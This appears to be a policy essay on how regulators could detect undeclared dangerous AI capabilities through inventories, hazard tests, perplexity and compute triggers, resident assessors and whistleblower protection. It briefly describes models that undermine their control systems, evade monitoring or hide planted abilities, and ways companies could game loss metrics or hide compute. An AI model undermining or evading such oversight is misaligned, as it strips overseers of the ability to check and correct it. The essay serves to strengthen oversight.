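Suppose overseers know of six hidden programmes. If three-quarters of such programmes eventually come to light, there have been eight in all. If only a tenth do, there have been 60. Overseers can't tell which is right from the six known cases alone. *I'm Sorry Dave* (2025), a paper on people and AI systems that betray an organisation from within, describes a similar problem in which organisations tend to underestimate covert activity because they treat a lack of evidence as evidence that nothing is happening.

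The sample also makes some detection methods look better than they are. Defectors seem effective partly because programmes without a defector are more likely to stay secret. Baker examined four countries where the IAEA investigated what turned out to be undeclared nuclear facilities. Tips from intelligence agencies were the main reason for the investigations in Syria, North Korea and Iran, while in Iraq the IAEA had special powers after the war. This is good evidence that the IAEA depended on tips, but it doesn't show how many undeclared facilities it never received a tip about.

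There are reasons to think that few successful nuclear weapons programmes remain unknown. Baker points out that a country needs others to know about its weapons if it wants to deter them or gain prestige, and that a new government may reveal its predecessor's secrets. Of the ten countries widely believed to have acquired nuclear weapons, only Israel and South Africa were slow to announce them. These reasons are weaker for AI. A model that speeds up a company's research is useful even if no outsider knows it exists, and the company cannot announce a capability that arose as a by-product if nobody has noticed it.

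Leaving out harmless programmes causes the opposite error. Trade secrets, closed rooms and dual-use equipment are common in ordinary industry. Daley gives the example of a fermenter, which can make beer, vaccines or biological agents. An analyst who has studied only weapons programmes knows how often such signs accompany a hidden capability, but not how often they appear without one, and needs both rates to judge how suspicious to be. Iraq in 2003 shows what a false alarm can lead to, but one case isn't enough to estimate a rate.

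Some of the AI evidence largely avoids this problem. Researchers who studied sparse parity also trained networks on random labels, and those who planted hidden behaviours compared the models with versions that had none. Those comparisons support claims about what a method can detect, but not about how common hidden capabilities are in commercial models. To estimate that, overseers would have to run the same tests on programmes chosen regardless of whether they seem suspicious, and publish the results even when the tests find nothing.

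They would also have to report when they don't know. Baker notes that for 2021 the IAEA was still evaluating whether there was undeclared nuclear activity in 60 of the 132 countries that had accepted its wider inspection rights. Counting those countries as having no undeclared activity would have made the inspection system look more successful than the evidence supported.

### When a capability becomes a harm

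Another objection is that a capability may cause harm only after a long time, or never. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) argues that the speed at which people and organisations change will limit AI's effects on society more than the speed of technical progress will. In medicine, for example, AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials still take years.

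In the weapons cases, an overseer who treated each ability as an imminent attack would have underestimated how much work remained. The Soviet Union needed a huge workforce to turn biology into weapons, Iraq had not finished a bomb when the war began in 1991, and the drug-discovery model's molecules existed only on a computer.

Kapoor and colleagues also see a growing gap between open-ended work and tasks with easily checked answers, where AI has advanced rapidly. In their first tests of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers that leading AI agents wrote. METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had doubled covered only well-specified tasks, so it doesn't contradict this result.

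Kapoor and colleagues expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly and want society to become more resilient, so they are not claiming that AI is unimportant or safe. Narayanan and Kapoor had already explained in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that they count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies.

Their argument is strongest for changes that need many organisations to act, but some harms need only one capable user. If each of n people with access to a model independently has a chance q of using it to cause a particular harm, the chance that at least one succeeds is

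1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

If each of 10,000 users has a one in 10,000 chance of carrying out a serious attack, the chance of at least one attack is about 63%. By contrast, if only one company in 10,000 adopted a new technology, the economy would hardly change. The chance of a serious attack can therefore become high while the average effect of AI on society is still small.

The weight this deserves depends on q. For chemical weapons, q may stay close to zero for nearly everyone, because a design is only a small part of what an attacker needs. Hacking has fewer physical obstacles, and even people without security training could get a working exploit from Mythos Preview. The model's ability to attack well-defended networks remained uncertain, however.

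Slow organisations can also make an attack easier, as the backlog of unrepaired flaws found by Mythos Preview suggests. The delays that hold back the benefits of AI can leave old software in use long after someone has learned to break into it. Kapoor and colleagues' argument for resilience therefore also supports detecting AI hacking abilities early, while there is still time to repair the software.

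A company can use a model internally without having to persuade customers to adopt it or wait for other organisations to change. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that wider effects on society could come later if a developer concentrates on internal uses such as AI research. An overseer who waited for those effects before investigating could miss several generations of models.

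## How oversight bodies can check what a programme does not declare

Suppose an overseer thinks there is a 20% chance that a model has a particular dangerous capability. A test that would detect it 60% of the time, and that never raises a false alarm, finds nothing. The chance that the capability is there falls to

0.2 × 0.4 ÷ (1 − 0.2 × 0.6) ≈ 9%.

If a test would detect the capability 95% of the time, a clean result leaves about a 1% chance that the model has it. After a clean result on a weaker test, the tester could also truthfully report finding no dangerous capability. An overseer willing to accept a 2% risk could approve the model after the first test, but not after a weaker one that leaves a higher risk than that.

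Repeating a weak test adds little if it misses the capability for the same reason each time. Overseers would learn more by adding a different test with unrelated weaknesses. Two independent tests that each detect 60% of cases would together miss 0.4 × 0.4 = 16%. If the chance of a hidden capability was 20% beforehand, two clean results would lower it to about 4%.

They also need to know the detection rate. They can estimate it by giving testers a mixture of ordinary models and models with a planted ability, like the password-locked ones, and counting how many planted abilities the testers find. A team that found 12 out of 20 would have an estimated rate of 60%, although with so few models the true rate could easily be 40% or 80%. Abilities that arise naturally may also be harder to find than planted ones.

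### Testing for hazards whatever the model is for

In a purpose-independent test, testers choose what to test for from a list of harms, regardless of what the developer says the model is for. For example, they give a tutoring program or a coding assistant the tools an attacker would have and try to find out whether it could help someone break into a network.

Since a single score can hide how much a model gains from extra computation, testers should report results at several token limits. In this invented example, two models take the same hacking test:

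| Token limit per task | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 30% | 30% |
| 10 million | 33% | 45% |
| 50 million | 33% | 58% |

Someone who saw only the results at 1 million tokens would rate the models equally. Model A has stopped improving, so 33% is probably close to the best it can do under this set-up. Model B is still improving, so 58% is only a lower bound. AISI now tests leading models at several token limits so that it can tell a weak model from a test that allowed too few tokens. It is also trying to define a "minimum informative budget" for each test by checking whether raising the limit still lets a model complete harder tasks.

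Testing gets expensive for long tasks. AISI estimates that an AI agent needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for an hour's work and billions for a week's. If an attempt with a limit of 50 million tokens costs $10 and the cost rises in proportion, an attempt with a billion tokens costs $200, and ten attempts at each of 100 tasks cost $200,000. A leading AI company can easily afford that, but a university laboratory probably can't. AISI is working on ways to predict the results of expensive tests from cheaper ones.

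Hazard tests would have helped in most of the AI cases. A tester could have discovered in a day that the drug-discovery software could propose poisons, and Anthropic's exploit tests did reveal what Claude Mythos Preview could do. Hazard tests would not have helped against Biopreparat, which was hiding laboratories, and testers can't test a model they don't know exists.

Testers can also miss a harm that isn't on their list. An overseer could set aside part of the budget for specialists from other fields to look for misuse that the developers haven't considered. The conference invitation prompted Collaborations Pharmaceuticals to look for such misuse. Open-ended searches are hard to score or compare, so they should supplement the standard tests.

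### Training computation as a trigger

Because thorough testing is expensive, overseers need a cheap way to choose which models to examine. Many laws use the amount of computation in training, which a company can estimate before training starts. California's threshold is 10²⁶ calculations, and the EU presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ poses systemic risk.

Caputo (2025) warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that such laws largely assume developers make models more capable by scaling up pretraining, even though companies were already turning to other methods.

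New information from Anthropic makes the Californian threshold look weaker still. In *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reports Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying that most of the Claude models released in 2026 each took fewer than 10²⁶ calculations to train, and many took far fewer. These included models that advanced the frontier.

Anthropic would still be covered if it had trained even one model above the threshold, but another company might build equally capable models without crossing it. California's total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. McCandlish's figures may leave these out, so the gap could be smaller than it looks.

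Lawmakers could lower the threshold, but they would have to keep lowering it. If better methods cut the computation needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year, a model that takes 10²⁶ calculations today would take about 10²⁵ in just over two years. Each time lawmakers lowered the threshold, it would also cover more harmless models.

### Limits based on perplexity

In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed using a measure of how well a model predicts text. When a language model reads a passage, it gives each possible next token a probability. Let pᵢ be the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, and n the number of tokens. Then

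loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) ÷ n, and perplexity = e^loss.

If the model gives the correct token a probability of one in eight every time, its perplexity is 8, as if it were choosing between eight equally likely tokens. If the probability rises to one in four, the perplexity falls to 4. Researchers measure perplexity on text the model has not seen in training, so it can't do well by memorising.

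Pachocki (2026) argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that most AI methods harness an intelligence that comes from training a model to predict a very large body of data. On this view, perplexity measures the source of a model's abilities more directly than a benchmark does. He wants developers to compare models by perplexity and to agree on common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, that they would not cross until they could better understand and monitor AI behaviour. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that Pachocki did not propose a first limit or a date.

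OpenAI also published figures for its own models, which fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to below 0.8 for the newest. News reports call these perplexity scores, but they must be losses, the logarithm of perplexity, because perplexity can't be less than 1.

Perplexity has a clear advantage over training computation as a measure of capability. If a company finds a more efficient way to train, its models can improve with no increase in computation, but their perplexity will still fall. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a METR employee who considers perplexity much better than computation alone for this reason. A company can also measure perplexity at the end of pretraining, before most of the later work on the model.

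In early December Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published his company's own loss figures and a reply. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks to using it as a limit. It does not measure what a model learns from reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. The Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, in *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), gives his comparisons of OpenAI models, and Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, adds one:

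| Models compared | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's internal capability scores |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and o1 | Almost the same | 127 and 142.5 |
| GPT-4o and o3 | Roughly the same | 127 and 149 |
| GPT-4.5 and o3 | Lower for GPT-4.5 | 137 and 149 |

A limit based only on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. Mowshowitz likewise finds little difference in OpenAI's pretraining scores between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. An overseer who followed only this measure would have missed the arrival of models that reason before answering. The figures are uncertain, because OpenAI used only a small amount of test text and one critic suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement.

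Kaplan also objects that companies could easily cheat by changing the training so that the loss looks worse while the model stays just as capable. Ivanov gives an extreme example in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*. A model that never produces the letter Z assigns it zero probability, so its perplexity is infinite on any text containing a Z, but it could otherwise be extremely capable.

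Even honest companies may produce figures that overseers can't compare. If two equally good models have a total loss of 80 on the same passage, but one divides it into 100 tokens and the other into 80, their average losses per token are 0.8 and 1.0. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters would solve this problem, but the choice of test text would still matter.

Kaplan also worries that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of teaching models to act against people's intentions. According to 凤凰网科技, Anthropic has evidence that flaws in some of its training exercises contributed to recent incidents. Kaplan has a commercial interest in which limits the industry adopts. The capability scores in his comparisons come from Anthropic's internal rating, so outsiders can't easily check them, and only the loss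 figures come from OpenAI's published data.

Ivanov estimated how much progress a perplexity limit would leave untouched, using 19 models with downloadable weights released between January 2025 and July 2026. A simple formula predicted each finished model's score on Epoch AI's capabilities index from its perplexity before fine-tuning and its release date. At the same perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 for the leading downloadable models, so models improved about

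6.9 ÷ 13.3 ≈ 52%

as fast with no improvement in pretraining. The 95% confidence interval is 35% to 75%. If leading companies' private models behave similarly, a limit on perplexity could at most roughly halve the pace of progress. Ivanov is unsure that they do, and companies under a limit would put more effort into other methods, which could make progress faster than the estimate suggests.

These weaknesses matter less if perplexity triggers a full assessment instead of acting as a limit. Kaplan also proposes tracking a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. An overseer could start an assessment whenever any of these measures, or training computation, passed a threshold. To avoid scrutiny, a company would then have to keep every measure from passing its threshold, which is hard with a useful model.

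But no trigger can replace the tests. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI development whom Mowshowitz quotes, says that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss. An overseer can tell from a fall in perplexity that a model has probably improved, but not whether it has become better at chemistry or poetry.

### A complete list of models and computing

An overseer can apply these triggers only to models it knows about. A complete inventory would list a company's large training runs, the models and saved versions they produced, and the computing power the company controls. It would also record who uses each model, with which tools, and whether the model still refuses harmful requests. Only the regulator would see the full inventory.

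No government currently requires such an inventory. Kwon and Casper point out that New York's registration rule will identify developers but not their internal systems, and that California doesn't register developers at all. A proposed federal law would let officials demand code, data and model weights, but they would first have to know which company to investigate.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose certain details of how they train their models, such as the software they use, according to a 2026 Stanford report cited in Bratton's *Billionaire Databricks and Perplexity Co-Founder Pitches AI Researchers*.

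AI companies sometimes volunteer part of this information. Anthropic's loss figures included three unreleased models, from August, September and November 2026. According to 机器之心, the November model scored well above Claude Fable 5.2, the company's best public model. OpenAI's figures also included an unreleased model from November. These disclosures are useful, but each company chose what to show, so outsiders can't tell whether there were other models.

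A regulator could check an inventory in much the same way as nuclear inspectors check material accounts. Suppose a company has 100,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ calculations a second, and uses 40% of that capacity on average. In 30 days, or about 2.6 million seconds, the chips perform

100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 2,600,000 ≈ 10²⁶ calculations.

If the company's declared training, experiments and customer use add up to only 6 × 10²⁵, it has to explain the remaining 4 × 10²⁵. Power bills and chip purchases provide independent checks on the total.

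Checking computing accounts would work much better for large projects than for small ones. A 5% error in accounts totalling 10²⁶ calculations would be 5 × 10²⁴, enough to hide the training of even a large specialised biology model. A company could also rent chips under another name.

Companies might also relabel work, for example by describing capability research as safety research. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, designed a classification for limiting the computation companies use to make AI more capable. They accept that the boundaries are fuzzy and would rather wrongly count harmless work as capability research than miss work that speeds up AI. To keep the system manageable, they largely ignore activities that need little computation. This would leave out a project like the drug-discovery experiment.

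Whether an inventory lists a project matters more than how the project is categorised, because the regulator can test the resulting model however the company describes the work. An inventory would have shown that Anthropic's staff were using Mythos Preview six weeks before its announcement. It would also have distinguished the early version from the much stronger one with the same name, but it would not have shown what either could do.

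The burden on companies should be modest, because they already need most of this information to run their own computers. Theft is a bigger danger, because a list of every unreleased model would be valuable to rivals and foreign intelligence services. The list should therefore leave out the weights and training methods.

### Assessors inside the company

Resident assessors work in a company's offices and can examine its records and talk to its staff. Their permanent presence makes it harder for the company to prepare for an inspection. Before 1991, Iraq could use the rooms that were inspected for other work between the twice-yearly inspections. Kwon and Casper note that American nuclear power plants have resident government inspectors with real-time access to monitoring data.

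AI companies began similar arrangements in late 2026, but these were voluntary, and the companies chose the assessors. The companies had pledged under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence to work with independent evaluators. In October Anthropic announced that it had started giving METR staff access like that of its own employees. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that publishing some safety-relevant information could help malicious actors or competitors, so the company lets outsiders examine the evidence and share their conclusions.

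OpenAI followed in November with four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The main terms differ:

| | METR at Anthropic | The four assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Access like an employee's | A scope agreed with each assessor |
| Redaction | Anthropic can require narrow redactions | OpenAI can remove confidential information |
| Publication | Anthropic has no veto | Assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can request delays |

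EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic gives six METR employees equipment and a place to work. In *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, Boero (2026) also stresses that Anthropic can't block their findings. The company's other evaluators, including SecureBio and Accenture, have less access and narrower publishing rights.

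The OpenAI projects are narrower. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine the systems that control them or their successors. The team will study training, testing and internal deployment. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's own tests detect behaviours such as deception and manipulation. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out rules on conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and disputes.

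Critics think OpenAI has promised more than it has delivered. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said outside researchers would get "employee level" access, and that many safety researchers consider the new programme far more restrictive. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees that it falls short of Altman's pledge but praises the choice of assessors and thinks it may satisfy the White House Accord.

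A narrow scope makes it easier to finish the work and to tell whether the company has cooperated. But OpenAI describes the subjects of assessment as alignment, safeguards and monitoring. Assessors with that remit could easily miss a model's unexpected skill in biology, because looking for one isn't part of their job.

In its first assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, METR used its access to learn that the company's private estimate was closer to its safety threshold than its public statement suggested. Outsiders had no other way to discover this. Bot Mutiny reports that the assessment took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff from 12 August to 29 October. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that even with this access, METR could not freely use Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

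Anthropic redacted much of the evidence, but METR had negotiated the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether METR's conclusions depended on the redacted material. Without such a right, a heavily redacted report could look complete. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Apollo Research has a similar right at OpenAI to explain publicly the limits on its work.

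Assessors need more than access. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, argued in comments reported by EconoTimes that their expertise and the ability to repeat their tests also matter. Reading documents and interviewing staff will not reveal a capability that arose as a by-product and that nobody in the programme has noticed, so assessors should also be able to run their own hazard tests on unreleased models.

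An evaluator's independence is also fragile when the company can withdraw its invitation. Anthropic's criteria require that evaluators hold no shares in the company and do not depend on it financially or operationally, but METR still needs the company's permission to continue. A legal right of access, like the one nuclear inspectors have, would remove the need for permission.

### Protection for employees who report concerns

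Insiders exposed Biopreparat and helped expose the full extent of Iraq's centrifuge work. An AI company's employees may similarly know about a model missing from its inventory or a test result that management has withheld. Legal protection makes it less risky for them to report this.

California's SB 53 protects staff who manage the most serious risks when they report a concern, but only if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. If an employee sues and shows that reporting contributed to the company's retaliation, the company must prove that it would have acted the same way without the report. The company must also send monthly updates to anyone who uses its anonymous internal channel.

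The protection does not cover contractors or engineers outside the risk team, even though one of those engineers may be the first person to notice an undeclared training run. A tester who suspects that the company stopped a test too early might also struggle to show a specific danger, because the weak test produced no evidence of one. Lawmakers could fix this by protecting good-faith reports of missing models, inadequate tests and misleading declarations, even if the employee cannot identify a danger.

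The EU's whistleblower directive covers more people, including contractors and job applicants, and it has applied to breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. It also protects people who go public in some circumstances, such as when the authorities have failed to act. But the protection still depends on a breach of the law, and having a dangerous capability isn't necessarily illegal.

Protecting whistleblowers costs the government little, but officials need the expertise to investigate what they report. Some reports will be mistaken, and a few may be malicious. Even Alibek's account of Biopreparat, which was broadly right, contained claims that did not hold up. Investigators should therefore treat a report as a reason to look for records or run a test, not as proof.

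### Reviewing research by its foreseeable results

Biology offers a way to review research before it starts, by considering what the work might produce regardless of its aim. The American government's 2024 policy on *dual-use research of concern* applies to work that it funds. The review has three main steps:

1. A researcher checks whether the project involves a listed germ or toxin, and whether it could reasonably be expected to produce certain dangerous results. These include making a disease spread more easily or resist treatment.
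2. A committee at the university or company reviews the answer and, if necessary, draws up a plan to reduce the risk.
3. The agency funding the work decides whether it can go ahead. Work that could create a more dangerous pandemic pathogen gets a further review at a higher level of government.

A scientist trying to develop a vaccine goes through the same review as anyone else planning the same experiment. This avoids the main weakness of the Biological Weapons Convention, which is that its prohibitions depend on the purpose of the work.

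The policy's future is uncertain. On 5 May 2025, the day before it was due to take effect, President Donald Trump ordered the White House science office to revise or replace it within 120 days. The order also suspended federal funding for the most dangerous experiments in the meantime. The deadline passed that September without a replacement, so universities had to follow rules that the government had already decided to revise or replace.

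The American policy would not have required a review of the drug-discovery experiment. The company was studying small molecules on a computer, whereas the mandatory reviews cover laboratory work with germs and toxins. The 2024 policy encouraged but did not require institutions to oversee computer models that could help someone design a dangerous germ. Privately funded work can fall outside the policy.

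An AI company could still apply the same principle by having reviewers consider, before a large training run, which abilities the training data and rewards were likely to strengthen. If a model earns rewards for solving hard programming problems, reviewers could reasonably expect it to get better at exploiting software, even if nobody wants it to. They would then schedule hacking tests during training instead of waiting until the end.

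Such a review could only cover by-products that somebody could foresee, and researchers have an incentive to describe the likely results in harmless terms. The review is most useful for deciding what to test, and the test results can improve later reviews.

### The case against closer checking

More checks will produce more false alarms, particularly if dangerous capabilities are rare. Suppose 10 out of 1,000 models have a dangerous capability, and a test detects 95% of them but wrongly flags 5% of harmless models. It will flag about 9.5 dangerous models and 49.5 harmless ones, so 84% of its alarms will be false.

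Overseers can reduce this problem by responding to an alarm with another test rather than a penalty. If the second test is equally accurate and its errors are independent of the first's, about 9.0 dangerous and 2.5 harmless models will fail both, and 78% of the remaining alarms will be correct. In 2003 the inspectors in Iraq asked for a few more months to check, but the American government went to war instead. Mistakenly delaying a model would do far less damage than that, but overseers should still require stronger evidence for more harmful responses.

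Checks also burden honest researchers. Large companies can hire staff to deal with regulators, while a small university group might abandon a useful biology model if it had to pay for a full assessment. Cheap screening tests and a publicly funded testing service would help. Rules that count too much work as capability research could also divert computing power from safety projects. Westover and Sheffield designed their exceptions partly to let companies use the rest of their computing power for safety.

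Inspection can also expose secrets. A report that describes exactly how testers got a model to design a weapon would help anyone trying to do the same, and details of a more efficient training method would help competitors. Visits to Pfizer under the biological weapons agreement helped turn the American drug industry against inspections. Assessors can limit this risk by working on the company's own computers and publishing their conclusions without the methods, but the public then has to trust the assessors.

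The most practical objection is that governments don't have enough qualified people. METR's assessment took about 27.5 weeks of full-time work to study one question at one company. Answering five such questions at six companies twice a year would take 1,650 weeks, or about 36 full-time staff. A government could afford their salaries, but it would have to compete with AI companies for the same specialists. METR is already working inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, which suggests that few organisations can do this work. If its methods failed to detect some kind of problem, it might miss that problem at both companies.

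These objections are good reasons to introduce checks gradually and concentrate on the largest developers. They are weaker reasons to rely on voluntary disclosure, because a company that looks hard for dangerous abilities has to deal with what it finds, while a competitor that does not look avoids that expense.

### Which checks to introduce first

Governments with limited staff can't do everything at once. A sensible order would be:

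1. **A confidential inventory of models and computing.** Even an excellent test is of little use if the dangerous model isn't on the list. Suppose again that there is a 20% chance of a dangerous capability. If half of a company's models are missing and each model is equally likely to have it, a test that detects 95% of cases has an overall detection rate of only 47.5%. A clean result leaves a chance of about 12%, which is worse than the 9% left by a 60% test of every model.
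2. **Hazard tests regardless of purpose.** Of these tools, only direct testing can establish what a model can do when nobody inside the company knows. Testers should begin with the most capable models on the inventory and report results at several token limits.
3. **Stronger whistleblower protection.** This costs little, so lawmakers can work on it while the testing programme grows. It is also the best way to find out that a company has deliberately left something off its inventory.
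4. **Resident assessors with a legal right of access.** They can check the inventory against company records and notice changes between formal tests. They come later because they need scarce expertise and would achieve more with an inventory and good tests to work from.
5. **Better triggers for full assessments.** Existing computation thresholds are a usable start. Perplexity and general capability scores can be added as regulators learn to compare them between companies.
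6. **Review by foreseeable result.** Reviewers need experience of which kinds of training produce which abilities, and the earlier checks would supply much of it. Biology laboratories are an exception, because they already have review committees and an accident there could cause harm before anyone has trained a model.

A regulator with only a few staff could begin with the inventory for the largest companies and a secure channel for reports from their employees. It could then pay outside specialists to test the models that look most worrying, without waiting for a laboratory of its own.
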